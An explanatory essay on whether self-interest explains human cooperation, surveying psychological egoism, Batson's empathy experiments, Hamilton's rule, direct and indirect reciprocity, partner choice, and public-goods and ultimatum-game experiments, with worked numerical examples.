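# Does self-interest explain cooperation and moral institutions? Evolution, norms and the social-Darwinist case against welfare

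## The question and its terms

People help strangers, punish cheats at some trouble to themselves, and pay taxes that feed families they will never meet. Biologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers have all tried to explain this. One family of explanations holds that cooperation, along with the moral rules and public institutions that depend on it, exists because it served somebody's self-interest. Some writers also argue that if evolution rewards competition, a welfare state that taxes successful people to support unsuccessful ones works against nature. Their opponents call this reasoning social Darwinism. Whether self-interest explains cooperation is a separate question from whether evolution gives any reason against welfare, but the answers to both depend on what "self-interest" means.

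### A game with four players

Economists study the problem with a public-goods game, in which the experimenter multiplies the players' contributions and divides the total equally among them. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each. Each may keep tokens or put them in a common pot, and every token in the pot yields 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all four give everything, each ends with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the three end with 24 each and the fourth, who kept 20 and collected 24 from the pot, ends with 44. The fourth player is a free rider, someone who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing.

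Each token a player puts into the pot brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the giver, who therefore loses 0.6 whatever the others do. A player who gives all 20 tokens loses 12. When *k* players give everything and the rest give nothing, each giver ends with 8*k* tokens and each non-giver with 20 + 8*k*. If only two players give, they end with 16 each, which is less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had given. Players who cared only about their own tokens and met only once would therefore keep their 20, although each would have had 32 if everyone had given everything.

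Taxes work roughly like this game, since a tax evader can still use the roads. The game leaves out features of real life such as repeated dealings, reputations and punishment, and much of the theory of cooperation concerns what they change.

### Three claims about self-interest

"Self-interest explains cooperation" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about fitness, that cooperative behaviour spread because it helped the genes behind it. Fitness here means an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations, not wealth, strength or merit, so a poor mother of six may well have more of it than a childless millionaire. The phrase can also be a claim about motives, that people cooperate only because each seeks their own advantage. Or it can be a claim about rules, that a rule persists because obeying it benefits each person who lives under it.

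People often treat these claims as interchangeable, but any one of them can be true while the others are false. *Altruism and morality* (Hodgson 2025) gives the example of a parent who dives into a freezing river after a drowning child. The fitness claim looks right here, since ancestors who protected their young left more descendants. The motive claim looks wrong, because the parent wants the child out of the water and, on Hodgson's account, acts on a rush of emotion and instinct, with reasons coming afterwards. The rescue also doesn't depend on any rule that rewards the rescuer.

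Suppose an anonymous blood donor gives because it gets her an afternoon off work. The motive claim is true of her. But the recipient is a stranger who will never learn her name, so the donation does nothing for her genes, and she is not obeying any rule. An observer could not tell her apart from the donor in the next chair, who may want only to help a stranger recover. In that case none of the three claims fits his donation, though a biologist might still be able to explain his general kindness.

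The remaining case is insurance. Imagine a hundred households, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance every year of a fire that would cost it 10,000. Each pays 100 a year into a fund, and any household that has a fire draws on it. The rule lasts because every household prefers a small certain loss to a small chance of ruin, so the rule claim is true. The scheme doesn't require a gene for buying insurance, and it works whether a buyer is thinking of himself, as many are, or only of keeping his children housed.

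The most damaging mistake is to confuse fitness with motive. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed", as though a gene's advantage were a secret purpose in the mind of the person who carries it. Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, use maternal love to show the mistake. Ancestral mothers whose feelings led them to feed, guard and stay near their infants had more surviving children, who inherited the capacity for those feelings. This explains how maternal love evolved, but a mother's motive is love for her child. The claim that she loves her child because she wants to spread her genes credits her with an intention she does not have. She could not act on such an intention anyway, since no mind can compute which of today's options will produce the most descendants in the distant future. Cosmides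 and her colleagues also make the more contested argument that selection equipped people with many specialised systems for different kinds of social dealing, but the distinction between cause and motive does not depend on that argument.

Biologists use the terms "altruistic" and "ultimate" differently from philosophers and psychologists, which adds to the confusion. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the actor wants, so even a creature with no mind could be altruistic. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean by altruism a desire for someone else's good for its own sake. A devoted parent is altruistic in the psychological sense but typically not in the biological one. Biologists also call the evolutionary cause of a behaviour its "ultimate" cause, while in the debate over motives an "ultimate" desire is one that a person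 has for its own sake.

### Are all motives selfish?

Psychological egoism is the claim that everyone's ultimate desires are all for their own benefit. Thomas Hobbes held a similar view because he thought every voluntary act aims at the actor's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that if egoism is true, people will help one another only when given a selfish reason, and anyone designing a public institution has to work within that limit.

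The usual argument for egoism is that people who help get satisfaction from helping, so satisfaction was their aim. Joseph Butler's reply, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), still seems right. He grants that every desire is the desirer's own and that fulfilling it is pleasant. If that is enough to make a desire "self-love", no creature can ever act from anything else, and we would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out his own advantage from one who ruins himself to take revenge or to save a friend. Butler also observes that the pleasure depends on a prior desire. Eating food pleases us more than swallowing a stone would because we already have an appetite for food. Similarly, someone who felt no concern for a neighbour would get no pleasure from the neighbour's good fortune.

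In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) make the same point in modern terms, arguing that reaching a goal may always bring pleasure without pleasure being the goal. This defeats an argument for egoism but does not show that egoism is false, because a helper might still be seeking the good feeling or an escape from a bad one.

The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades trying to settle that question by experiment. To find out which of two goals a person was really pursuing, he arranged things so that the person could get one without the other. People use the same method in everyday life. Suppose Suzie badly wants to go to a concert and is suddenly charming to Frank, who has money. Frank cannot tell whether she wants him or a ticket. When she then receives two tickets in the post and invites John instead, Frank knows she wanted the ticket.

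In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, students watched what they believed was live video of a fellow student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The video was a recording and Elaine was an accomplice. When she explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, the experimenter asked the watching student to take her place. The researchers had given some students a questionnaire that made Elaine seem very like themselves, which tends to raise empathy, and had given others one that made her seem very different. They also let some students leave at once if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials.

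If empathy moves people to help only because another's pain is unpleasant to watch, students who can easily stop watching Elaine receive shocks should leave rather than take her place. Most of those who felt little in common with her did leave. When they could leave, 18 per cent offered to take the shocks, against 64 per cent when they would have had to go on watching. Among those who saw her as similar, an easy exit did not reduce willingness to help, since 91 per cent offered when leaving was easy and 82 per cent when it was hard.

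Egoists can reply that the empathetic students may have expected Elaine's distress to haunt them after they left, so that leaving was no escape. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily subjects thought they could put the victim out of mind, and empathy was still associated with helping. Egoists can also reply that people may help because they fear what others will think. In another of Batson's studies, students read notes from a lonely freshman called Janet and could volunteer to spend time with her. Those asked to imagine her feelings offered more time, even when they believed that no one would learn of a refusal. But concern for others has limits, and when Batson's team told subjects that the shocks would be clearly painful, many empathetic subjects took the easy exit too.

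The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this work as impressive but not conclusive. A subject who believes in an all-seeing God does not think any refusal is secret, and no experiment has yet ruled out fear of divine punishment. A helper may also be following a norm for its own sake, which would be neither selfish nor, strictly, altruistic. Fear of God would be consistent with egoism, but an ultimate desire to do what the norm requires would refute it as surely as altruism would. Egoism is a claim about every motive of every person, so one real exception is enough to refute it, and its defenders now respond to each result by proposing a new selfish motive.

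Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson approached the question through evolution instead, in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. Selection favoured parents who reliably looked after their children. A purely selfish parent would do this by seeing that the child is hurt, feeling distress, believing that helping will end the distress, and then helping. A parent who simply wants the child to be well needs fewer steps. The selfish design can fail at each extra step, for instance if the parent finds an easier way to calm down. So selection probably gave parents at least some direct concern for their children. *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (Schulz 2011) reports that the philosopher Stephen Stich finds three of the book's four evolutionary arguments unconvincing and thinks egoists can answer the fourth in several ways. One answer is that evolution might have fixed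 the belief "helping will make me feel better" so firmly that it never fails. The argument from parental care is therefore suggestive at best, but it does undercut the common assumption that natural selection must have made us egoists.

### When utility can be anything

Economists have a milder-sounding version of the motive claim, that people maximise utility. Hodgson directs his critique at Herbert Gintis, an economist who did much to show that people are not simply selfish. Gintis helped run experiments in which players passed up money they could have had. He concluded that the players were still maximising utility, but with preferences that took other people into account.

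Hodgson's objection rests on the difference between a payoff, which the experimenter can see (tokens, for example), and utility, which nobody can see. The claim that people maximise their payoff can be tested. In the four-player game it predicts that nobody gives anything, so a single generous player is evidence against it. The claim that people maximise their utility is compatible with any choice. If a player gives all 20 tokens, the glow of giving must have been worth more to her than the 12 she lost, and if she gives none, it must have been worth less. In Hodgson's example, someone who picks an option worth $4 over one worth $5 might enjoy losing. Inconsistent choices don't refute the claim either, because a diner who orders steak one day and fish the next may have seen a programme about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson calls the claim unfalsifiable rather than a tautology because people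 may not be maximising anything, but no observation could show that.

Utility functions are still useful. If an economist commits to a particular one, with a stated weight on other people's tokens, the next experiment can prove it wrong. But only the added assumption about that weight makes the claim testable. Gintis himself granted, in a 2015 paper with Dirk Helbing, that the model expresses preferences but does not explain them. So utility maximisation is not evidence that kindness is really selfish.

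Hodgson then goes too far in holding that anyone who gains utility on balance by helping is still self-serving, so that true altruism must lower the altruist's overall utility. Butler's point is an objection to this. If utility merely records what a person chose, a gain in it is not evidence of selfishness, and if it means satisfaction, the satisfaction may be a by-product of helping. Batson and Shaw accordingly define altruism by its goal and do not require sacrifice. In what follows, self-interest has its ordinary sense of a motive to seek one's own advantage, which a person can lack. Experiments can then address whether people show what economists call strong reciprocity, a disposition to cooperate and punish cheats even when they expect a net loss.

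### Institutions, transfers and norms

A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow. An institution is a set of explicit rules, with roles and incentives that uphold them, such as a court or a pension system. A norm is welfare-enhancing if it leaves the people living under it better off in total after enforcement costs. If the four players all follow a norm of giving everything, each gains 12 tokens compared with the outcome in which nobody gives. The norm enhances welfare if enforcing it costs each player 3 tokens, but lowers welfare if enforcing it costs each player 15.

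Redistribution means taxes and transfers that leave incomes more equal than the market did. One proposal is universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test or work requirement. Another is a negative income tax, a guaranteed income that the state withdraws gradually as earnings rise. With a guarantee of 10,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, a person with no earnings receives 10,000, a person earning 8,000 receives 6,000 and ends with 14,000, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of 20,000. A basic income of 10,000 with a 50 per cent tax on all earnings would also leave the person earning 8,000 with 14,000. The two schemes can therefore produce the same final incomes, but a basic income is paid to rich and poor alike without an income check, while a negative income tax is paid only to people earning below the cutoff, and the authorities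 must know their income to set the payment.

Explaining how such a practice arose, or why it lasts, does not by itself show that anyone ought to keep or abolish it. Cosmides and colleagues likewise hold that evolved behaviour is not moral merely because it once raised fitness.

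## How natural selection can favour helping others

People who care about others presumably had ancestors who did too, and those ancestors left descendants despite the fitness they lost by helping. This needs explaining, because simple arithmetic suggests that they should have been outcompeted by people who didn't help. Let *c* be the fitness a helper loses by an act of help and *b* the fitness the recipient gains, with *b* larger than *c*. In the examples below, *c* is 1 and *b* is 5.

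Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the arithmetic for a population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a population of 101 people, for example, 50 might help whomever they meet and 51 help nobody. A helper gains 5 units of fitness from meeting any of 49 of the 100 others and loses 1 in every meeting, for an average of 1.45 per meeting. A non-helper gains 5 from meeting any of 50 of the 100 others and loses nothing, for an average of 2.5. Non-helpers therefore leave more offspring and helpers dwindle, even though a population of only helpers would average 4 and one without any helpers would average 0.

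Natural selection can favour helping only if helpers receive help more often than they would by chance. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, write the condition as β × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper, and β is the extent to which help goes to helpers rather than non-helpers. If the benefit is 5 and the cost is 1, β must exceed 0.2. Theories of cooperation differ in how they explain this bias.

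### Relatives

*The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, by the biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), explains how natural selection can favour helping relatives. Suppose a rare gene leads its carriers to help their full siblings. The carrier loses *c* and the sibling gains *b*, and the sibling has a one-half chance of having inherited a copy of the same gene from the same parent. On average the gene gains *b*/2 for every *c* it loses, so it spreads if *b*/2 is greater than *c*. The general condition, Hamilton's rule, is *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness: one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for cousins.

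With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, helping a sibling brings the gene a net gain of 1.5 and helping a half-sibling a gain of 0.25. Helping a cousin brings a net loss of 0.375, and selection would favour it only if the benefit exceeded 8. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. With those numbers his genes would only break even, and they would gain if he saved a third brother or a ninth cousin.

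Any two humans share nearly all their DNA, but *r* isn't close to 1 for everybody because it measures only the share of genes that helper and recipient both inherited from a recent common ancestor. Hamilton separated a helpful act's effect on these genes from its effect on the recipient's other genes. The other genes are a random sample of the population's, so helping them increases every variant in proportion to how common it already is. No variant gains on another this way, so only help that reaches the shared copies affects which variant spreads.

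Under these conditions, selection tends to increase a quantity that Hamilton called "inclusive fitness". People tend to miscount it by adding in all the children of a person's relatives. Hamilton's calculation starts with a person's own adult offspring, subtracts those due to other people's help, and adds the extra offspring that relatives had because of the person's help, multiplied by *r*. If a woman raises four children, one of whom survived only because her sister helped, and her own help lets her brother raise two more than he otherwise would, her inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + ½ × 2 = 4.

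Nobody has to know any of this to act in line with it. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe how people, like other primates, judge kinship from cues such as who is close to their mother, whom they grew up with, and likeness of face and smell. Adoptive parents get many of the same cues from an unrelated child, and love the child. Hamilton noticed that even indiscriminate helping might spread in species whose members seldom move far from their birthplace, because neighbours tend to be relatives. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that this advantage disappears in the simplest models, because the neighbours who receive the help also compete with the helper's other relatives for places to live.

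How much the rule explains is in dispute. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that nobody can directly measure how an act of help affects expected offspring, and that the effects of several people's help often don't add up. If it takes two people to lift a tree off a trapped cousin, one helper alone achieves nothing and the second saves a life, so no single value of *b* describes what either contributes. Biologists usually respond by fitting a straight line to data on help and offspring and reading *b* and *c* off the slopes. Values obtained this way satisfy the rule whenever the trait has spread, but they predict nothing new because the calculation starts from the fact that it spread. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), the rule in this form covers all natural selection, even where *r* is zero, which leaves room for argument about what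 it explains. In response, van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a family of rules that includes the classical one, along with others that have extra terms for effects that don't add up. The factor of eight for cousins is therefore exact only in simple cases. But costly help generally tends to evolve more easily among close kin, which fits the fact that people give much of their costliest help, such as raising children and donating organs, to relatives.

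### People who help in return

Unrelated people help one another too. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient returns the help later, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Hamilton modelled the idea as a game in 1981. Two players meet repeatedly, and each time each player decides whether to help the other. After every meeting, they meet again with probability *w*. Axelrod ran computer tournaments of this game, and the winner was a strategy called tit for tat, which helps at the first meeting and then copies the other player's last move.

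Whether cheating a tit-for-tat player pays depends on *w*. Someone who reciprocates gains *b* − *c* in the first round, the same again with probability *w*, again with probability *w*², and so on, which adds up to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). Someone who always cheats gains *b* in the first round and nothing after that. Reciprocating is at least as good when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

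Suppose helping gives the recipient 5 points and takes 1 from the helper. With a partner who reciprocates, reciprocating does at least as well as always cheating only if the chance of meeting again after each round is at least 0.2. If that chance is 0.5, reciprocating earns 8 on average and cheating earns 5. If it is 0.1, reciprocating earns about 4.4 and cheating still earns 5. Someone could instead alternate, cheating in one round and helping in the next, which earns 6 when the chance is 0.5. Reciprocating does at least as well as alternating under the same condition, a chance of at least 0.2.

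This shows that reciprocity can persist once most people practise it. It doesn't show how reciprocity started, since a lone reciprocator among cheats loses 1 at each first meeting and gets nothing back. Reciprocity can spread from small clusters, however. If partners have an even chance of meeting again, a reciprocator gains 8 with each fellow reciprocator and loses 1 with each cheat, so reciprocators among cheats do better than the cheats if more than one in nine of their partners are reciprocators. Relatives who live near one another could form such a cluster, and Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that reciprocity began this way.

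Mistakes are a bigger problem. If Ann and Ben both play tit for tat and Ann fails to help by mistake, Ben refuses her in the next round, while Ann copies his last move and helps. They then take turns refusing each other until one of them makes another mistake. One remedy is to forgive some refusals. Nowak gives the probability of forgiving as 1 − *c*/*b*, which is 0.8 in the running example. Another remedy is to repeat a move that worked and switch after one that didn't, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. If both players use it, they both refuse once after Ann's mistake, both do badly, and both go back to helping. Nowak describes tit for tat as good at starting cooperation among cheats, and win-stay, lose-shift as better at maintaining it.

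In earlier simulations, cooperation usually required the cost of helping to be low relative to the benefit, and it tended to come and go. Reciprocators displaced cheats, the population drifted towards helping everybody regardless, and the cheats returned. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, reported that large populations mostly avoid this cycle. His simulated players meet randomly chosen partners, play an endlessly repeated game, and then tend to copy whoever did better, while a few take up a new strategy at random. When the cost of helping was about 95 per cent of the benefit, the typical level of cooperation was 54 per cent in a population of 100, 97 per cent in one of 1,000 and 99 per cent in one of 10,000. In populations of 1,000 or more, cooperation stayed high until the cost reached 99.7 per cent of the benefit, and collapsed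 at 99.8 per cent. In a large population with a steady supply of new strategies, many kinds of reciprocator survive side by side, which slows the drift towards helping everybody.

These results apply to long relationships. They hardly changed when each game had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending after every round, but such a game still lasts a thousand rounds on average. They also depend on players often switching to random new strategies, with as many as one player in a hundred doing so each generation. That rate is implausibly high for genetic mutation, but not for people who try out habits and copy their neighbours.

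Real reciprocity seems to depend a good deal on such learning. Researchers have struggled to get pairs of chimpanzees to keep up tit for tat in lifelike conditions. In one experiment that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, children in Boston played a computer game in which another child gave them a sticker or took one away. Four-year-olds already took revenge, but the habit of returning a gift developed only gradually up to the age of nine. Hearing stories in which characters returned favours encouraged children to return gifts. Reciprocity doesn't always lead to kindness. In a repeated sharing game in Fiji, older children increasingly chose the selfish option, so copying their partners reduced cooperation.

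Trivers thought that selection for reciprocity had shaped friendship, gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats. If he was right, someone can repay a favour out of gratitude without calculating the odds of meeting the other person again.

### People with a good name

People who receive help often never return it. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) the zoologist Richard Alexander argued that third parties can help the helper instead, and Nowak and Karl Sigmund published an influential model of this indirect reciprocity in 1998. Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the reputation of the person in need, and suppose that honest people help anyone they don't know to be a cheat. An honest person who takes one turn as donor and one as recipient then gains *b* − *c*. A cheat gives no help and receives it only from donors who don't know their reputation, so gains (1 − *q*)*b* on average. The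 honest person does better when *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, or *q* > *c*/*b*. In the running example, if donors know half of all reputations, an honest person gains 4 and a cheat 2.5. If they know only a tenth, the honest person still gains 4 but the cheat gains 4.5.

Nowak and Sigmund's players kept track of one another by image scoring, in which helping raises a person's score and refusing lowers it, whoever the recipient is. Suppose Carla is a notorious cheat and Dana refuses to help her. Dana's score falls, so Ed refuses to help Dana and his score falls too. Refusals and low scores then spread among people who were only trying to discourage cheating. Dana could protect her score by helping Carla, but if everyone did that, cheats would go unpunished and multiply. So for reputation to work, people have to be able to refuse a cheat without losing their own good name.

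Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, compare four rules for assigning reputations. Under all of them, helping a person in good standing earns a good name and refusing one earns a bad name. They differ in the name a donor gets after dealing with a person in bad standing:

| Rule | Helps a person in bad standing | Refuses a person in bad standing |
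|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | bad | good |

Shunning has a different fault, because it gives anyone who meets a cheat a bad reputation, whatever they do. In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 256 rules that take into account the act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's. Eight of them, now known as the "leading eight", supported cooperation especially well. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not scoring or shunning. Under all eight, people must help those in good standing, and a person in good standing is expected to refuse to help a cheat, according to Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*.

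Even a good rule needs reasonably accurate information. Let *u* be the chance that someone who means to help fails to, and *v* the chance that observers attach the wrong label. An honest person who manages to help someone in good standing gets a good name with probability 1 − *v*, while a cheat gets one with probability *v*, so labelling errors reduce the advantage of honesty. For the ordinary helping game, the equations of Jiang and colleagues give the condition *b*/*c* > 1/[(1 − *u*)(1 − 2*v*)]. With both error rates at 2 per cent, the benefit must exceed only 1.06 times the cost. If observers got 40 per cent of labels wrong and *u* stayed at 2 per cent, the benefit would have to exceed 5.1 times the cost.

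That formula assumes that everyone holds the same opinion of everyone else, right or wrong. When people judge privately, they disagree. If Dana refuses to help Carla because she thinks Carla is a cheat, Ed, who thinks Carla is honest, sees Dana as mean and refuses to help Dana in turn. Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that it is hard to sustain cooperation with the leading eight norms when information is private and unreliable. Gossip and public records help by bringing opinions into line, which may be one reason why only humans, who have language, seem to practise indirect reciprocity in its full complexity.

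Groups complicate this further, since the same contribution benefits people with good reputations and people with bad ones. Wei and colleagues modelled a three-player public-goods game and found that the most robust rules share the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". People contribute when everyone else in their group has a good reputation and stop when anyone else has a bad one. When contributions were multiplied by only 1.1, so that cooperation brought little surplus, these were the only cooperative rules that cheats could not undermine. Under a few of them, cooperation died out if too many people began with bad reputations, because almost nobody could recover a good one.

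### Freedom to choose partners

Someone who gets a poor deal can also leave, which creates competition that biologists call partner choice. In "A mutualistic approach to morality" (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber based a theory of fairness on it. They claim that where people can freely choose whom to work with, each ends up with a share in proportion to what they contribute.

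Suppose someone fishing alone lands 1 kilogram an hour, while two people fishing together land 2 kilograms for every hour that either puts in. If Ann works six hours and Ben three, they land 18 kilograms together, whereas alone they would have landed 6 and 3. If neither could find another partner, both would gain from any division that gave Ann more than 6 kilograms and Ben more than 3. A domineering Ann could take 14 kilograms and leave Ben 4, which is still more than he would have landed alone.

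If everyone can change partners without losing anything by it, Ben can look for another three-hour worker, and the two of them would land 12 kilograms. If one of them tried to keep 8, the other could offer a better split to another underpaid three-hour worker, and this outbidding stops only when each gets 6. So Ben will not accept less than 6 from Ann. Two six-hour workers would land 24 kilograms and get 12 each by the same process, so Ann will not accept less than 12. Ann and Ben land 18 kilograms together, so the only split both will accept is 12 for Ann and 6 for Ben, which gives her twice the fish for twice the hours. An equal split of 9 each would not last, because Ann could get 12 elsewhere.

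People who habitually take too much lose their partners, while those who habitually give too much keep their partners but end up with less for themselves. Baumard, André and Sperber argue that over many generations this pressure favoured people who really want to share in proportion to contribution. Someone who cheats whenever it looks safe will sometimes misjudge and get caught, so being fair is the most efficient way to earn a reputation for fairness.

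The result depends on how easily people can leave. If finding a new partner takes 2 kilograms' worth of effort, Ann's share can settle anywhere between 10 and 14. If Ben's only alternative is to fish alone, she can take almost 15. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that most societies in history have been closer to that situation than modern Western ones are, with tight kin groups and few chances to change neighbours or spouses, and that partner choice also matters less in some foraging societies. But apes seem to choose their partners in some kinds of cooperation, so the human capacity to do so is probably old. It is less clear how much of the human sense of fairness grew out of partner choice.

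Critics also say that the theory leaves out unconditional concern. If Ben cannot work at all, his contribution is zero and so is his proportionate share. Yet most people think that a child born with a severe disability has a claim on others, regardless of what the child will contribute. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell raised a similar objection in 2015 to evolutionary accounts that tie morality to cooperation within groups. They pointed to concern for animals and to modern convictions, such as the belief in human rights, that extend to people whatever their capacity to cooperate.

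Partner choice can explain some concern for the helpless. In 1996 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described the banker's paradox, in which people most need credit when they are the worst credit risks. Similarly, an injured hunter most needs help when he is least able to return it. Anyone may be injured one day, so a companion who would stay regardless is worth more than one who would leave once helping stopped being worthwhile, and people might compete to be that kind of companion. This would explain deep loyalty to friends who have fallen on hard times, but not concern for strangers who could never have been chosen as companions.

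### Help that is still hard to explain

Each of these mechanisms weakens as groups grow. Relatedness falls quickly outside the family. Reciprocity becomes difficult with even four players, because a player who responds to a free rider by contributing nothing also punishes the two who gave. A strict policy of giving only if everybody gave last time is easily disrupted by mistakes in a large group. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of failing to give by mistake, a pair gets through a round without a mistake 98 per cent of the time, but a group of a hundred does so only 37 per cent of the time. A more lenient policy leaves room for free riders. Under a rule in Nowak's 2006 paper, selection favours cooperation among people who deal only with their neighbours in a social network if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the average number of neighbours, so a ratio of 5 is enough with four neighbours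 but not with six.

Cooperation in small circles can also get in the way of cooperation in large ones. An official who gives contracts to his cousins and old friends is practising kin altruism and reciprocity at the public's expense. Henrich and Muthukrishna add that kinship and reciprocity cannot explain why neighbouring peoples in the same environment cooperate in different activities, or how societies grew from small communities to vast states within the last 12,000 years. Some peoples cooperate only in war and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in house building and ritual. To explain these patterns, many researchers look to competition between groups and to the institutions that groups build.

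If *w* and *q* are both zero, neither kind of reciprocity favours helping a stranger, however large the benefit. But people can rarely be sure that a meeting is the last. Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby argued in 2011 that selection would therefore favour generosity even towards people who seem unlikely to reappear, because cheating a lasting partner by mistake loses much more than helping a passing stranger by mistake. Suppose a lasting relationship has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each meeting. Reciprocating with such a partner is worth 40 and cheating them 5, so mistaking a lasting partner for a passing stranger loses 35, while helping a real passing stranger loses 1. Helping is better on average if there is more than about a 3 per cent chance that the stranger will become a lasting partner. Only evidence from anonymous experiments can show whether this is enough to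 explain how people treat strangers in them.

Reciprocity explains less well why people help those who plainly can never repay them, such as famine victims on another continent. A donor whose friends hear of the gift may gain a better reputation, but that cannot explain gifts nobody hears about. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, the readiness to give blood anonymously or to help the poor is a feature of only some populations, which would be surprising if it came directly from instincts all humans share.

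## Do people cooperate when it does not pay them?

To test whether people help others when they will get nothing in return, economists bring strangers into a laboratory, keep them anonymous to each other, and pay them real money according to their choices. If the players never meet again, they cannot benefit from gratitude or a good reputation. Those who still give up money to help or punish a partner seem to be showing strong reciprocity.

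### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play a four-player public-goods game with the same 20 tokens and payoffs as in the opening example. The students played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with an extra stage, in which each player saw what the others had given and could assign them points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three and so on up to 30 for ten.

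Suppose three players give everything and a free rider gives nothing. The three then have 24 tokens each and he has 44. If each of the three buys two punishment points against him, he loses 60 per cent of his earnings and ends with 17.6. He would have had 32 if he had also given everything. The punishers end with 22 each, so the punishment leaves all four players poorer.

The punishment stage tripled contributions when the computer reshuffled the groups every round, and more than doubled them when the groups stayed together. It should have changed nothing if players cared only about money. Such players would never buy a punishment point in the last round, since it costs tokens and cannot bring any back. Expecting no punishment then, they would give nothing, so nobody could gain by punishing in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

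| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter added the punishment stage and dropped as soon as they removed it. Players punished the lowest contributors most heavily. In a fixed group, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings.

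The higher contributions are weak evidence of generosity, because a selfish player who expects punishment should also contribute. The punishment is harder to explain by self-interest. In a fixed group, an early punisher may get the tokens back, since a punished free rider gives more in later rounds. In the reshuffled groups, that benefit goes mostly to other people. A player there had only about one chance in 1,800 of facing the same three people in the next round, but more than one chance in three of unknowingly meeting at least one of them again. Fehr and Gächter later ran a version in which no two players met twice, and cooperation again flourished with punishment and broke down without it.

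Threats might lose their effect over more than ten rounds. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), groups of four played for 40 rounds, long enough for players to learn to ignore disapproval that carried no fine. As the title indicates, fines sustained cooperation better than disapproval did.

### Refusing money and fining on another's behalf

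In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, report that responders are very likely to reject offers of less than a quarter of the sum. High stakes make little difference, even in an Indonesian experiment where players divided three months' income.

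Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, but they may do so only to avoid rejection. If responders reject four in five offers of 20 out of 100, a proposer who offers 20 keeps 16 on average, while one who offers 40 keeps 60 if the responder accepts. Average gifts fall considerably in experiments where responders cannot refuse. Self-interest does not predict the rejections, because a responder who rejects an offer gives up money to deny the proposer an unfair gain.

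People will also pay to punish a wrong done to somebody else. In Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party game, an allocator has 100 units and may give any number to a recipient who has none. An onlooker has 50 units and can spend them to punish the allocator, who loses three units for each one spent. When the allocator gave less than half, 55 per cent of onlookers paid to punish, and they punished more as the gift got smaller. Between 70 and 80 per cent of recipients expected onlookers to punish.

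Nearly all the players in such games had been university students in rich countries, so the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues arranged for fieldworkers to run the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent among the Lamalera of Indonesia, according to *The Resurrection of Group Selection as a Theory of Human Cooperation* (Price 2008), a critical review of the project. Players did not consistently offer the minimum in any society. Differences in how much people traded in markets and how much their livelihood depended on working with non-relatives together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers.

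Willingness to punish varied as well. The Hadza of Tanzania often rejected low offers, while the Machiguenga of Peru showed little concern about fair shares. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people turned down offers of more than half, which Henrich's team linked to a local custom that large gifts put the receiver in debt. People seem to bring their own society's rules into the game, so the results are poor evidence for a universal taste for equal shares, but better evidence that people everywhere care about something besides the money offered.

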